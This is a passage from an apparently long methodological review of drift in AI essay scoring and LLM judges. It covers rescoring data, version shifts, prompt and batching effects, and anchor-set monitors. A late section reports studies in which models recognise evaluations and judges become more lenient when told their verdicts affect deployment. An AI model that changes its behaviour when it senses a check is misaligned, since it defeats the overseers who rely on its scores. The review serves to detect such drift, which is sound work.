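Texas schools can also ask for a person to rescore a student's written answers. Menchaca reports that rescoring requests for reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had originally assigned 58 percent of them, and people had assigned the other 42 percent.

These numbers are hard to interpret, though they look bad for the scoring system. Schools ask for rescoring when a score seems too low, so regression to the mean would raise some scores even if nothing was wrong with the engine. The effect is likely strong for essays, because the engine and human raters often differ by a point. The success rate also seems to have fallen, since the number of raised scores only doubled while requests tripled. That fits schools having first sent in the most doubtful scores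 and later sent in many more.

The shares of scores given by the engine and by people also don't show which made more mistakes. In 2024 the engine gave about 72 percent of final scores, but people got the harder responses. To compare error rates, we would need to know how many of the 64,489 requests were about engine scores and how many were about human scores. A fairer test would have experts rescore random samples of engine-scored and human-scored responses of similar difficulty, without seeing the original scores.

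The errors still matter to students. In 2025, one Dallas high school sent in 59 students' tests for rescoring, and 22 came back with higher scores, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Seven of those students went from failing their English test to passing it.

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level, as the Texas Education Agency (2026) told school districts. This puts human effort where a single point matters most, and students no longer depend on their school to request a rescore. But because the policy applies only to students just below a boundary, some of them will move up, while students who are just above it through a lucky score will stay there. The pass rate can therefore rise even if students' writing and the scoring standard stay the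 same, and comparisons with earlier years have to allow for that.

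## What makes an AI judge's scores change?

Texas decides when to retrain its scoring engine. A developer who uses an AI judge often has less control, because another company runs the judge and can change or withdraw it. The developer can also change the scores by editing the judge's prompt or putting several outputs into one request, and some scores vary even when nobody has changed anything.

### Identical requests, different scores

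In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. The rate was lower for most pairs, but it was above 20 percent for about a quarter of them.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of random sampling. The answers in each pair were about equally good, so the judges had little reason to prefer one. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers, which can itself change a verdict.

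Sunkavalli tested how random sampling affects essay scores by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely word. This removed between 38 and 100 percent of the variation among repeated scores, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's average score by more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. Random sampling therefore makes single scores less reliable but doesn't by itself cause drift.

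Repeating the call and taking the majority verdict reduces the variation. Yagubyan's judges needed 11 votes, on average, for the majority to match the 50-vote verdict 95 percent of the time. Fixing the random seed, which makes the software repeat the same random choices, only hides the variation. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty argued in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) that the repeated verdict is still a single draw and may be atypical.

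Even at temperature 0, a judge may give the same input different scores on different runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers process many customers' requests together, and that the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculations. When two scores are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the judge gives. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) found that this noise changed 0.5 to 2.1 percent of decisions by five small models.

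### Silent changes behind an API

Developers usually reach a hosted judge through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The provider can change the judge without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, a different hidden system prompt, and quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory.

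To find out how often this happens, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each one model from one provider. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). These probabilities normally fluctuate around a stable average, so a lasting shift suggests that the provider has changed something.

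The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had nine changes in the equivalent of monitoring one endpoint for 4.1 years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 years. At the average rate, OpenAI would have had about six. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the changes, but they also made up most of the sample. Lambda and Nebius told the researchers they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

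No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers set a strict threshold, so they may have missed smaller ones. Their method also needs an API that returns probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace provided them. The method can't show whether a judge's scores have moved, which is a bigger limitation for anyone using one. One detected change was probably just a superficial difference in how the software represents tokens. Still, the check costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so it is a cheap way to find out when to rescore some known outputs.

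### New model versions

The best evidence on new versions comes from Sunkavalli, who had 12 judges score 2,377 essays in 110,571 calls, for about $460. The judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, all on Amazon's platform. The essays included 977 written in Portuguese as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, which scores five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The other 1,400 were in English, and only 11 judges scored them because one became unavailable partway through.

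On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56. Two judges with similar correlations can therefore differ by more than a full step on each competency.

Trained human raters differ much less in severity than AI judges do. On the English essays, the average scores of two human raters differed by about 1 percent of the score range, compared with 15 to 33 percent between the harshest and most lenient AI judges. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, but after allowing for this, the AI judges' severity still varied about 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

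Five pairs of judges each consisted of an older and a newer version from the same company. The table shows how the newer version's scores on the Portuguese essays differed from the older version's.

| Old → new version | Average difference from human scores | Shift | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | +45 | .51 → .51 | .32 → .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | −133 | .51 → .53 | .36 → .25 |
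| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | −19 | .55 → .56 | .36 → .35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | +125 | .47 → .50 | .18 → .33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 → −40 | −71 | .50 → .53 | .38 → .38 |

(Some shifts differ by a point from the rounded averages.)

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would explain, and their direction varied, even within the Sonnet family. Correlation stayed the same or rose slightly each time, so a developer who checked only correlation would have had no reason to reject any of these updates. The largest shift, 133 points, is about two-thirds of a scoring step on each competency. Over a year, the human raters in Park's study shifted on average by no more than about an eighth of the distance between two scores, though Park measured that distance differently.

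QWK clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted before collecting the data that updates would change severity and leave QWK level. In the table, QWK rose when the new version's average was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away, which may explain the changes. The exception was Llama, which went from 30 points too lenient to 40 points too harsh. Its distance from the human average hardly changed, which probably explains why its QWK didn't either. A developer who monitors only QWK will therefore notice many version changes but could miss one like this.

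A provider hosted all the judges, so these shifts may come partly from changes in its serving system and not just from new weights. A developer who uses the same service would see the same effect on the scores whatever the cause.

During the study, a provider also withdrew one of the judges. It closed Claude Sonnet 4 to accounts like Sunkavalli's after the judges had scored the Portuguese essays but before they started on the English ones. Every judge rescored 12 fixed test essays at intervals, so the withdrawal was obvious immediately, when all 12 requests failed. A withdrawal is easy to notice, but the old judge can't score anything new, so a developer can compare it with its replacement only on outputs it has already scored.

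### Calibration and a 20-essay monitor

Sunkavalli next tested whether a small set of human-scored essays could correct a judge's severity. The simplest correction finds the average difference between the judge's scores and the human scores, then adjusts all later scores by that amount. Without correction, the judges' typical error (root mean square error) was 191 points. Correcting with 10 essays reduced it to 167, and with 100 essays to 160. Linear equating, which also adjusts how spread out the scores are, reduced it to 154. A more flexible method did worse, at 178, because it also fitted accidental features of the small sample.

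Removing a judge's average error still leaves most of the error, because the judge isn't equally far off on every essay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points and an average error of 189, so removing the average error completely would leave $\sqrt{243^2 - 189^2} \approx 153$ points.

That is too much for decisions about individual students. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the essays would pass with their human scores but fail with scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 essays cut this to 10 percent, but another 16 percent then passed with its scores and failed with the human ones, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

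Calibration works much better for comparing averages across versions. If a program switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' writing would appear to get 133 points worse. Calibrating each version separately on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, and 95 percent of the time the remaining error was within 13 points.

A single adjustment may also treat weak and strong writers differently. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges scored weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite. To keep regression to the mean from distorting the comparison, Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's.

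Detecting a version change is much easier than correcting for it. The test used a paired t-test to compare the old and new versions' scores on the same 20 essays. In simulations based on the collected scores, it detected each of the four largest shifts at least 86 percent of the time, with false alarms about 5 percent of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift in Claude Opus took about 100 essays. Small samples are enough because both versions score the same essays, so differences in essay quality cancel out. The difference between the two versions' scores had a standard deviation across essays of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. The average difference over 20 essays therefore has a standard error of about 10 to 23 points, which is small compared with a shift of 133 points.

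This monitor compares the judge only with its predecessor, so it requires the predecessor's scores on the same essays but no human scores. Each score in the test was an average of three calls. Repeating the check continuously without accumulating false alarms is a separate problem.

Uncertainty about the human scores limits what can be concluded from the other results. The Portuguese scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the data include only one set of scores per essay and don't identify who gave them. A judge that is 189 points harsher than these scores isn't necessarily 189 points too harsh. Errors in the human scores also lower the correlations and add to the error that remains after calibration. On the English essays, the two human raters' scores correlated at only .62 to .77. We can be more confident in the 219-point spread and the version shifts, because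 they compare judges with each other.

Sunkavalli designed the calibration tests and the monitor after seeing the main results, so findings from both deserve less weight than the measured score shifts. All the judges had to answer within 100 tokens, which left little room to reason before scoring, so judges that reason at length might behave differently.

### When a judge only picks the better answer

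Replacing a judge that only picks the better of two answers can also change the results. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. It reports each judge's accuracy on four datasets with human judgements or other reference labels.

A newer or larger judge was often no more accurate. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both gains came from moving from Qwen3's smallest model to the next size up. On a deliberately tricky dataset, that step raised accuracy from 46 to 62 percent. Successive MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points.

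But two releases with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. On one dataset, the latest MiniMax release judged about 86 percent of pairs correctly. If the previous release was equally accurate but made its mistakes on different pairs, the two would disagree on about 28 percent of them. A test for a difference in accuracy would miss this, because both releases would make the same number of mistakes. To find out whether an update has changed a judge, a developer has to compare the verdicts from before and after it pair by pair.

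Old biases can also survive an update. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32 percent of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and even 14.7 percent of the latest MiniMax model's. Asking the same judge several times doesn't solve this, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. With five votes instead of one, the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46 to 48 percent.

### Edited prompts

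Developers often edit a judge's prompt to make its instructions clearer or its output easier to process. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight stored outputs from Gemini with three versions of a judge prompt. The average score out of 10 was 0 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third.

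This is an extreme case from a very small sample. The judge marked all eight outputs as breaking the required three-part format with the first prompt, and none with the other two. Much of the difference in scores therefore probably comes from how strictly each prompt enforced the format, which would be closer to a new rubric than to drift. Zhu recommends pinning the version of the prompt as well as the model, and never pooling scores from different versions.

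Rewording a judge's instructions can also change its scores when the criteria stay the same, which is drift by the definition used here. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw every item twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another, to separate the effect of the wording from the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was largest for ratings from 1 to 5, about three times as large as on the next most affected task. Ratings like these are common in rubric-based scoring.

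Rewording a prompt can easily change the question by accident. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their test partly because one of its rewordings had reversed the meaning of the answers. Changing a prompt's structure is even riskier. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges became much harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.8 standard deviations.

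A judge's scores can also stay the same when they should change because a developer has changed the criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers alone. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed every verdict, but only 17 percent changed in one set of results and 32 percent in another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Even so, the result is a good reason to test a new rubric both on outputs whose scores should change and on outputs whose scores should stay the same.

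### When requests share context

Fatigue and memory of earlier essays don't affect a judge that gets each output in a separate request. But separate requests cost more because each one repeats the instructions, so developers often put many outputs into one prompt or conversation. The judge's context then includes the other outputs and its own earlier verdicts.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either alone or after a series of earlier questions and answers. When most of the earlier answers were the same, the next answer moved towards them by about five percentage points on average. The shift was the same after five earlier answers as after fifty, whereas fatigue would grow with time. About 7 percent of the models' replies had no clear answer, and if all of them went against the finding, the effect would nearly disappear. Human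 raters in Hughes and Keeling's experiment showed the opposite effect, giving essays higher scores after a poor one.

Judging several outputs in one prompt can have larger effects. Xie and Alanwar had five small models judge 2,000 items in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. Shuffling changed 11 to 22 percent of the decisions on two tasks, flagging harmful comments and grading short answers. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4 percent. With larger models, shuffling changed 6 to 15 percent. On the easier task of rating reviews, only about 3 to 4 percent of decisions changed.

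Batching barely changed accuracy, because new errors replaced old ones, but it did shift some average scores. Google's Gemma 4 flagged 49 percent of the comments as harmful when it saw them one at a time and 31 percent when it saw them in batches. A developer who began batching to save money could mistake the drop for a real fall in harmful comments.

An earlier score in the prompt can also influence a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) told eight judges that a text was a revision and gave them a previous score for it, picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the judges then scored lower, by up to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a follow-up test, neither telling the judge to ignore the earlier score nor having it reason step by step removed the effect. The problem resembles backreading by a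 supervisor who can see the rater's score, and it has the same remedy. The software can leave the earlier score out of the prompt, which works better than a warning.

Criteria scored in the same call can affect each other's scores. When Sunkavalli had six of the judges score each competency in a separate call, this halo effect fell by about half.

### How far pinning a version helps

Pinning means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. Pinning prevents the sudden shifts that come with planned updates. There is also some evidence that pinned versions stay stable. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025.

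Pinning isn't always possible, though. In May 2026, Temkit found no dated names for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's list of models, and warned that the models behind the general names might change without notice. Even when a model has a dated name, the provider could still change the system that serves it or withdraw the model.

Running an open-weight model on one's own computers solves more of the problem, because nobody else can then replace or withdraw it. An open-weight model hosted by a provider lacks this protection, as the 34 suspected changes to such models suggest. A developer who runs the model must also pin the software and hardware, since updating either can change the calculations. Pinning the model doesn't prevent score changes caused by edited prompts or shared context, so the developer should record the full request, including the order of any outputs in it.

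Like a fixed essay-scoring engine, a pinned judge can become less accurate as the outputs it scores change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of answers to maths problems, one right and one wrong. The answers came from older models that solved about a fifth of the problems. Every judge was less accurate when comparing answers from newer models that solved nearly half.

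Part of that drop may have occurred because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But training the judges on the newer answers instead raised their accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, so outdated training also contributed. The retrained judges did about as well as the originals on the older answers, and sometimes better. These were small, specialized judges, and a general-purpose model with a rubric might lose accuracy more slowly.

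A developer who keeps the old judge can compare this month's scores with last month's on the same kind of output, but the judge may get worse at scoring what newer models produce. Retraining can restore its accuracy, but someone then has to measure the new version's severity.

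## Can a fixed set of human-scored examples detect a changed AI judge?

An anchor set is a fixed group of human-scored outputs that an AI judge rescores at intervals. It is the counterpart of validity papers in essay scoring. Because the outputs stay the same, any lasting change in the scores the judge gives them must come from the judge.

Without anchors, a developer can see that scores have changed but not why. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that a large American retailer uses for its recommendations and search results. The monitor keeps a history of the judge's scores and flags sudden and gradual changes, but either the judge or the recommendation system could have caused them.

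This kind of check suits AI judges better than human raters in two ways. A judge that gets each output in a separate request can score the same anchor a hundred times without remembering it, while a human rater may remember a validity paper. One judge also does all the scoring, so every anchor score is evidence about the same rater.

### How Li's monitor works

Li combines two checks. In one, a cheap judge scores all of a product's outputs and a stronger judge scores a sample of them. This check raises a system alarm if quality seems to have fallen on any topic. The other check uses anchors to watch the strong judge:

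1. Before monitoring starts, people score the anchors on several criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness. These scores never change.
2. The strong judge scores every anchor too. If $y$ is the judge's score and $h$ the human score, both from 0 to 1, the gap between them is $g = (y - h + 1)/2$. A gap of 0.5 means that they agree, and a lower value means that the judge is harsher. The average gap, $g_0$, is the baseline.
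3. During monitoring, the program regularly picks an anchor at random, for example after every fifth live output, and the judge scores it again.
4. The program uses the new gap to settle a bet on whether the judge has changed.

The program starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, it multiplies its money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The money grows when the gap is below the baseline and shrinks when it is above. A second bet, with the sign reversed, pays off if the judge has become more lenient. (Li's description has the two directions the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

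Here are four steps for one criterion, with a baseline of 0.5 and $\lambda$ fixed at 1:

| Anchor | Human score | Judge's new score | Gap | Money on "harsher" | Money on "more lenient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.41 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.23 | 0.74 |

Four anchors provide very little evidence, but the money in each bet compounds. If it grew by 5 percent per anchor, it would reach 100 after about 95 anchors. With five criteria there are ten bets, and the anchor alarm goes off when the money in any one of them reaches 100. Li's program also adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, betting more when earlier gaps have mostly been in one direction.

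### Why the developer can look after every score

An ordinary test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it is run once. Rerunning it after every new score raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With just 27 independent tests, that chance would be 75 percent. Li tried a common form of repeated testing, a z-test on a rolling window of recent scores, and it raised false alarms on 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed.

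The bets avoid this problem because they are fair as long as the judge hasn't changed. New gaps then average $g_0$, so the money stays the same on average. Nobody can expect to profit from a fair game, however they choose their bets and whenever they stop. If the money reached 100 in more than 1 in 100 streams without drift, a gambler who always stopped at that point would finish with more than 1 unit on average, because the money can never go below zero. This can't happen in a fair game, so each bet reaches 100 in at most 1 percent of such streams, and any of the ten bets does so in at most 10 percent. In general, for $R$ criteria and a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is $2R/\alpha$.

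This guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. Li treats the judge's stored first scores as its exact average, but a live judge's scores vary from one call to the next. If single scores vary by about 0.1, a baseline from 200 anchors will typically be off by $0.1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.007$. Over many thousands of rescorings, even this small error could lead to a false alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the error.

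The test may also be slow to detect a change after a long stable period. Li bases each bet on the average of earlier gaps, and months of normal results would keep that average close to the baseline. In Li's experiments, the judge always changed after the 300th of 1,200 outputs, so the results don't show how long this delay would be. A CUSUM chart largely avoids the problem because its sum can't fall below zero. A developer could restart the bets every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

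### Was it the judge or the product?

Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, but a harsher judge can set off both alarms. The system alarm may come first, and the developer might then blame the product. Li therefore adds a guard window. If the anchor alarm goes off before the system alarm, or within a set number of outputs after it, the monitor attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the product.

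Li tested this with human-rated answers from an AI assistant. In one experiment, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of the five criteria and hardly changed the other. Detection depended heavily on how Li set up the anchors:

| Anchors | How often the judge rescored one | Runs that detected the change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20th output | 4 of 60 (7%) |
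| 150 | Every 8th output | 37 of 60 (62%) |
| 200 | Every 5th output | 60 of 60 (100%) |

In the last row, the median delay was 498 outputs, or about 100 rescored anchors. Two of the 60 alarms were probably false alarms raised before the change, because Li reports 97 percent detection for the same test when comparing it with other methods. On a second dataset of summaries, the largest setup caught the change in 50 of 60 runs.

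Li varied the number of anchors and the frequency of rescoring together, so the table can't separate their effects. Frequency probably matters more. After the change, the judge did only 45 rescorings in the first setup and 180 in the last. A larger set represents the product's outputs better, but it doesn't provide evidence faster if the judge rescores anchors at the same rate. At Li's prices, all 240 rescorings in a run cost about 37 cents, while people have to score each new anchor by hand. A developer with only 50 anchors should try rescoring them more often before adding new ones.

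The switch to Flash was an easy test of attribution, because a more lenient judge can't make a product look worse. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, with instructions to save the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score in borderline cases. In 120 runs with this change, the monitor wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product 29 times with a guard window of 50 outputs, 18 times with 150, and 10 times with 300. With the widest window, it correctly attributed them to the judge in the other 110 runs. On the summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores more, it did so in all 120.

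In half of these runs the product had also got worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. The verdict therefore means that the developer can't trust the system alarm until someone has dealt with the judge, and the product may have got worse too.

A wider window makes the developer wait longer before blaming the product, but a busy product may generate 300 outputs in minutes. Having too few anchors is much more harmful. When the judge's scores were artificially lowered by a large amount, a monitor with 50 anchors, one rescored at every 20th output, wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 98 of 120 runs.

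Li also tested a Page–Hinkley detector, which is related to the CUSUM chart. After calibration on 60 streams without drift, it raised false alarms on only 8 percent of new drift-free streams, but it detected the switch to Flash 8 percent of the time.

### How many anchors does a comparison need?

A developer can also rescore the whole anchor set at once and compare the new scores with the old ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends doing this whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or output settings change, and adding scheduled checks in long projects. An alarm from Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability check would be another good reason to rescore the set.

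Suppose each anchor's new score minus its old score has a standard deviation of $s_d$ across anchors. With $n$ anchors, the average difference has a standard error of $s_d/\sqrt{n}$. A paired test at the 5 percent level flags an average more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To flag a true shift of $\delta$ 80 percent of the time, that shift has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

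$$n = \left(\frac{2.80\, s_d}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If the old and new scores both have a standard deviation of $s$ and their correlation is $r$, then $s_d^2 = 2s^2(1-r)$. Since $\delta/s$ is the SMD, this gives

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,(1-r)}{\text{SMD}^2}$$

| Shift to detect (SMD) | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
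| 0.3 | 18 | 35 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 79 | 157 |
| 0.1 | 157 | 314 | 628 |
| 0.05 | 628 | 1,256 | 2,512 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many anchors. More anchors are also needed when the old and new scores are less correlated. In the switch from Gemini Pro to Flash, the correlation was 0.88 for helpfulness but only 0.46 for verbosity, so detecting the same SMD for verbosity would take about 4.5 times as many anchors. Averaging several scores per anchor should reduce the number needed, because it removes some of the random variation that lowers the correlation.

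For helpfulness, the switch raised scores by 0.064 on average and left 64 percent of them unchanged. If all the other scores moved by one step of 0.25, $s_d$ was about 0.14, and a paired comparison would need about 36 anchors. Li's monitor took about 100 rescorings to detect the change, partly because it checks continuously across ten bets. It also compares the judge with people, and their ordinary disagreements add noise.

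A developer could reduce this noise by running the bets on the difference between the judge's new scores and its first scores. The bets would still be fair if the judge hadn't changed, so detecting a change doesn't strictly require human scores, as with Sunkavalli's 20-essay monitor. Human scores are useful for showing whether the change is an improvement, since a new version may have moved closer to people's judgement.

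Repeated comparisons need a stricter limit. A developer who runs a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate every week has about a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5 percent, the developer can divide the 5 percent among the 52 tests, which raises the limit from 1.96 to about 3.3 standard errors. The stricter limit requires about 2.2 times as many anchors as the table shows.

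### Which outputs make good anchors?

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses "anchor" in another sense, to mean a single model whose answers a judge compares with those of every other model. The paper tested 22 models as anchors on 750 prompts, and the strongest and weakest produced the least accurate rankings. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those comparisons could not show which of the others was better.

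A set of human-scored anchors should probably cover the whole score range, with extra outputs in the middle. Almost any judge will give an incoherent output the lowest possible score, so that output can't reveal that a judge has become harsher. But a set of only middling outputs would miss a judge that has stopped using the top score.

Borderline outputs are especially sensitive to changes in a judge. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses prompts for which two possible next words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which word is more likely. With up to five such prompts per endpoint, the researchers found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests to a different model. Similarly, a small change in a judge may alter the score of an output on the border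 between a 3 and a 4 without affecting the score of a clear 3.

However, scores on borderline examples also vary more when the judge hasn't changed, and a set full of them would exaggerate a change's effect on live scores. It seems best to use a random sample of live outputs to estimate how far the product's scores have moved, and a separate borderline group for early warning. If developers use the judge's own scores to find borderline outputs, they should have the judge score those outputs again for the baseline, because regression to the mean could otherwise look like drift.

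Anchors should also cover the product's main topics. Suppose 20 of 200 anchors are about code, and a new version of the judge scores code 0.3 points lower but other topics the same on average. If individual score changes otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average across all 200 anchors falls by 0.03, or about 2.4 standard errors. A weekly test with the stricter limit would usually miss that drop. The average across the 20 code anchors falls by about 9 standard errors. Li's anchor test pools all topics and would have the same weakness.

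Nesen and colleagues describe such an uneven change at a retailer. The team there edited a judge's prompt, mainly to make its replies easier to process and to reduce the number of alerts, and the edit affected scores differently for three kinds of product recommendation.

Judges that only pass or fail an output need larger sets, because only changed verdicts show which way the judge has moved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test needs 153 informative comparisons to detect a 60–40 split and 617 to detect a 55–45 split. If an update changes a fifth of a judge's verdicts and 60 percent of those changes are from pass to fail, the developer would need about 765 anchors to get 153 changed verdicts. The number of changed verdicts can reveal an update much sooner if it is well above the number that normally change between two runs of the same judge.

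### Does the judge have to be unaware of the check?

People can score differently when they know they are being checked. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), observers recording disruptive behaviour agreed with two assessors much more when they knew about the check than when it was hidden. They also adjusted their criteria to match the assessor's when they knew who was checking.

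In normal use, nothing rewards an AI judge for doing well on anchors, but models can often recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. The study measured only whether models can recognize a test when asked, so it doesn't show that they behave differently in one.

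The link between models recognising a test and how they behave seems weak so far. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of test recognition and behaviour in open models, and only 1 of 15 correlations was statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used a fixed set of prompts to look for changes in models' behaviour. AI judges gave the prompts an average of 6 out of 7 for looking like tests. But among prompts about self-interest, how test-like a prompt looked was almost uncorrelated with how much drift it revealed. Neither paper studied judges rescoring anchors, so this evidence is indirect.

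*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that judges respond to what developers tell them about a check. Three judges labeled the same answers safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence in the prompt about the consequences for the model that wrote them. On one safety dataset, all three judges flagged fewer subtly harmful answers when the prompt included that sentence. The largest drop, from 33 to 23 percent, occurred when a judge was told that high-scoring models would reach millions of users. The effect was less consistent on a second safety dataset, where one judge became no more lenient on such answers. On the first dataset, the judges' labels for polite refusals hardly changed, which is another reason to include borderline anchors.

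Gupta and colleagues also report finding no mention of these consequences in one judge's written reasoning. They searched for keywords, including ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production" that would normally appear now and then in reasoning about harmful answers. Finding none raises some doubt about whether the search worked.

For an AI judge, then, secrecy mostly means using the same prompt for anchors and live outputs. The prompt shouldn't say that an output is a check. It also shouldn't include the human score or a previous one, given what Kapetanovic and colleagues found about earlier scores. Drawing anchors from the product's real outputs also helps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that signs of test recognition were much closer to their normal level in simulated deployments than in traditional evaluations. These precautions require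 almost no effort, so they are worth taking even if most judges would behave the same without them.

### Leakage and refreshing

Leakage is probably a bigger risk than a judge detecting that it is being checked. Li took anchors from public datasets, so a later judge may have been trained on both the outputs and their human scores. It could then agree closely with people on the anchors but much less on new outputs. Private anchors from a developer's own product are safer. Each rescoring sends the output to the judge's provider, but the human score can stay on the developer's computers.

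Developers can also cause leakage by using the anchors to improve the judge's prompt. After several rounds, the prompt may fit those 200 outputs better than it fits others. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a process in which a drift alarm leads the team to retune the judge on an enlarged benchmark. This is a sensible way to repair a judge, but the team should remove any output used for tuning from the anchor set.

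Even a private set becomes outdated as products and people's standards for them change. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that their comparison models have to be updated to match the ability of the models being ranked, and human-scored anchors have a similar problem. If a product improves until nearly every output earns top marks, an anchor set full of weak outputs is little help in checking its current scores.

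Li leaves the best way to refresh anchors as an open question. Essay scoring suggests replacing them gradually, so that each version of the set shares many outputs with the last. For example, a developer could replace 50 of 200 anchors every three months:

1. Rescore the old set first, to make sure that the judge hasn't already drifted.
2. Have people score the new anchors, with some old ones mixed in unmarked. If the old ones get different scores from before, the human standard has moved, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old.
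3. Have the judge score the new anchors several times to set their baseline, and only then retire 50 old ones.

Without the first step, the new baseline could include unnoticed drift. The candidates can come from routine human checks. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, people score about 300 outputs every week, with extra weight on newer items.

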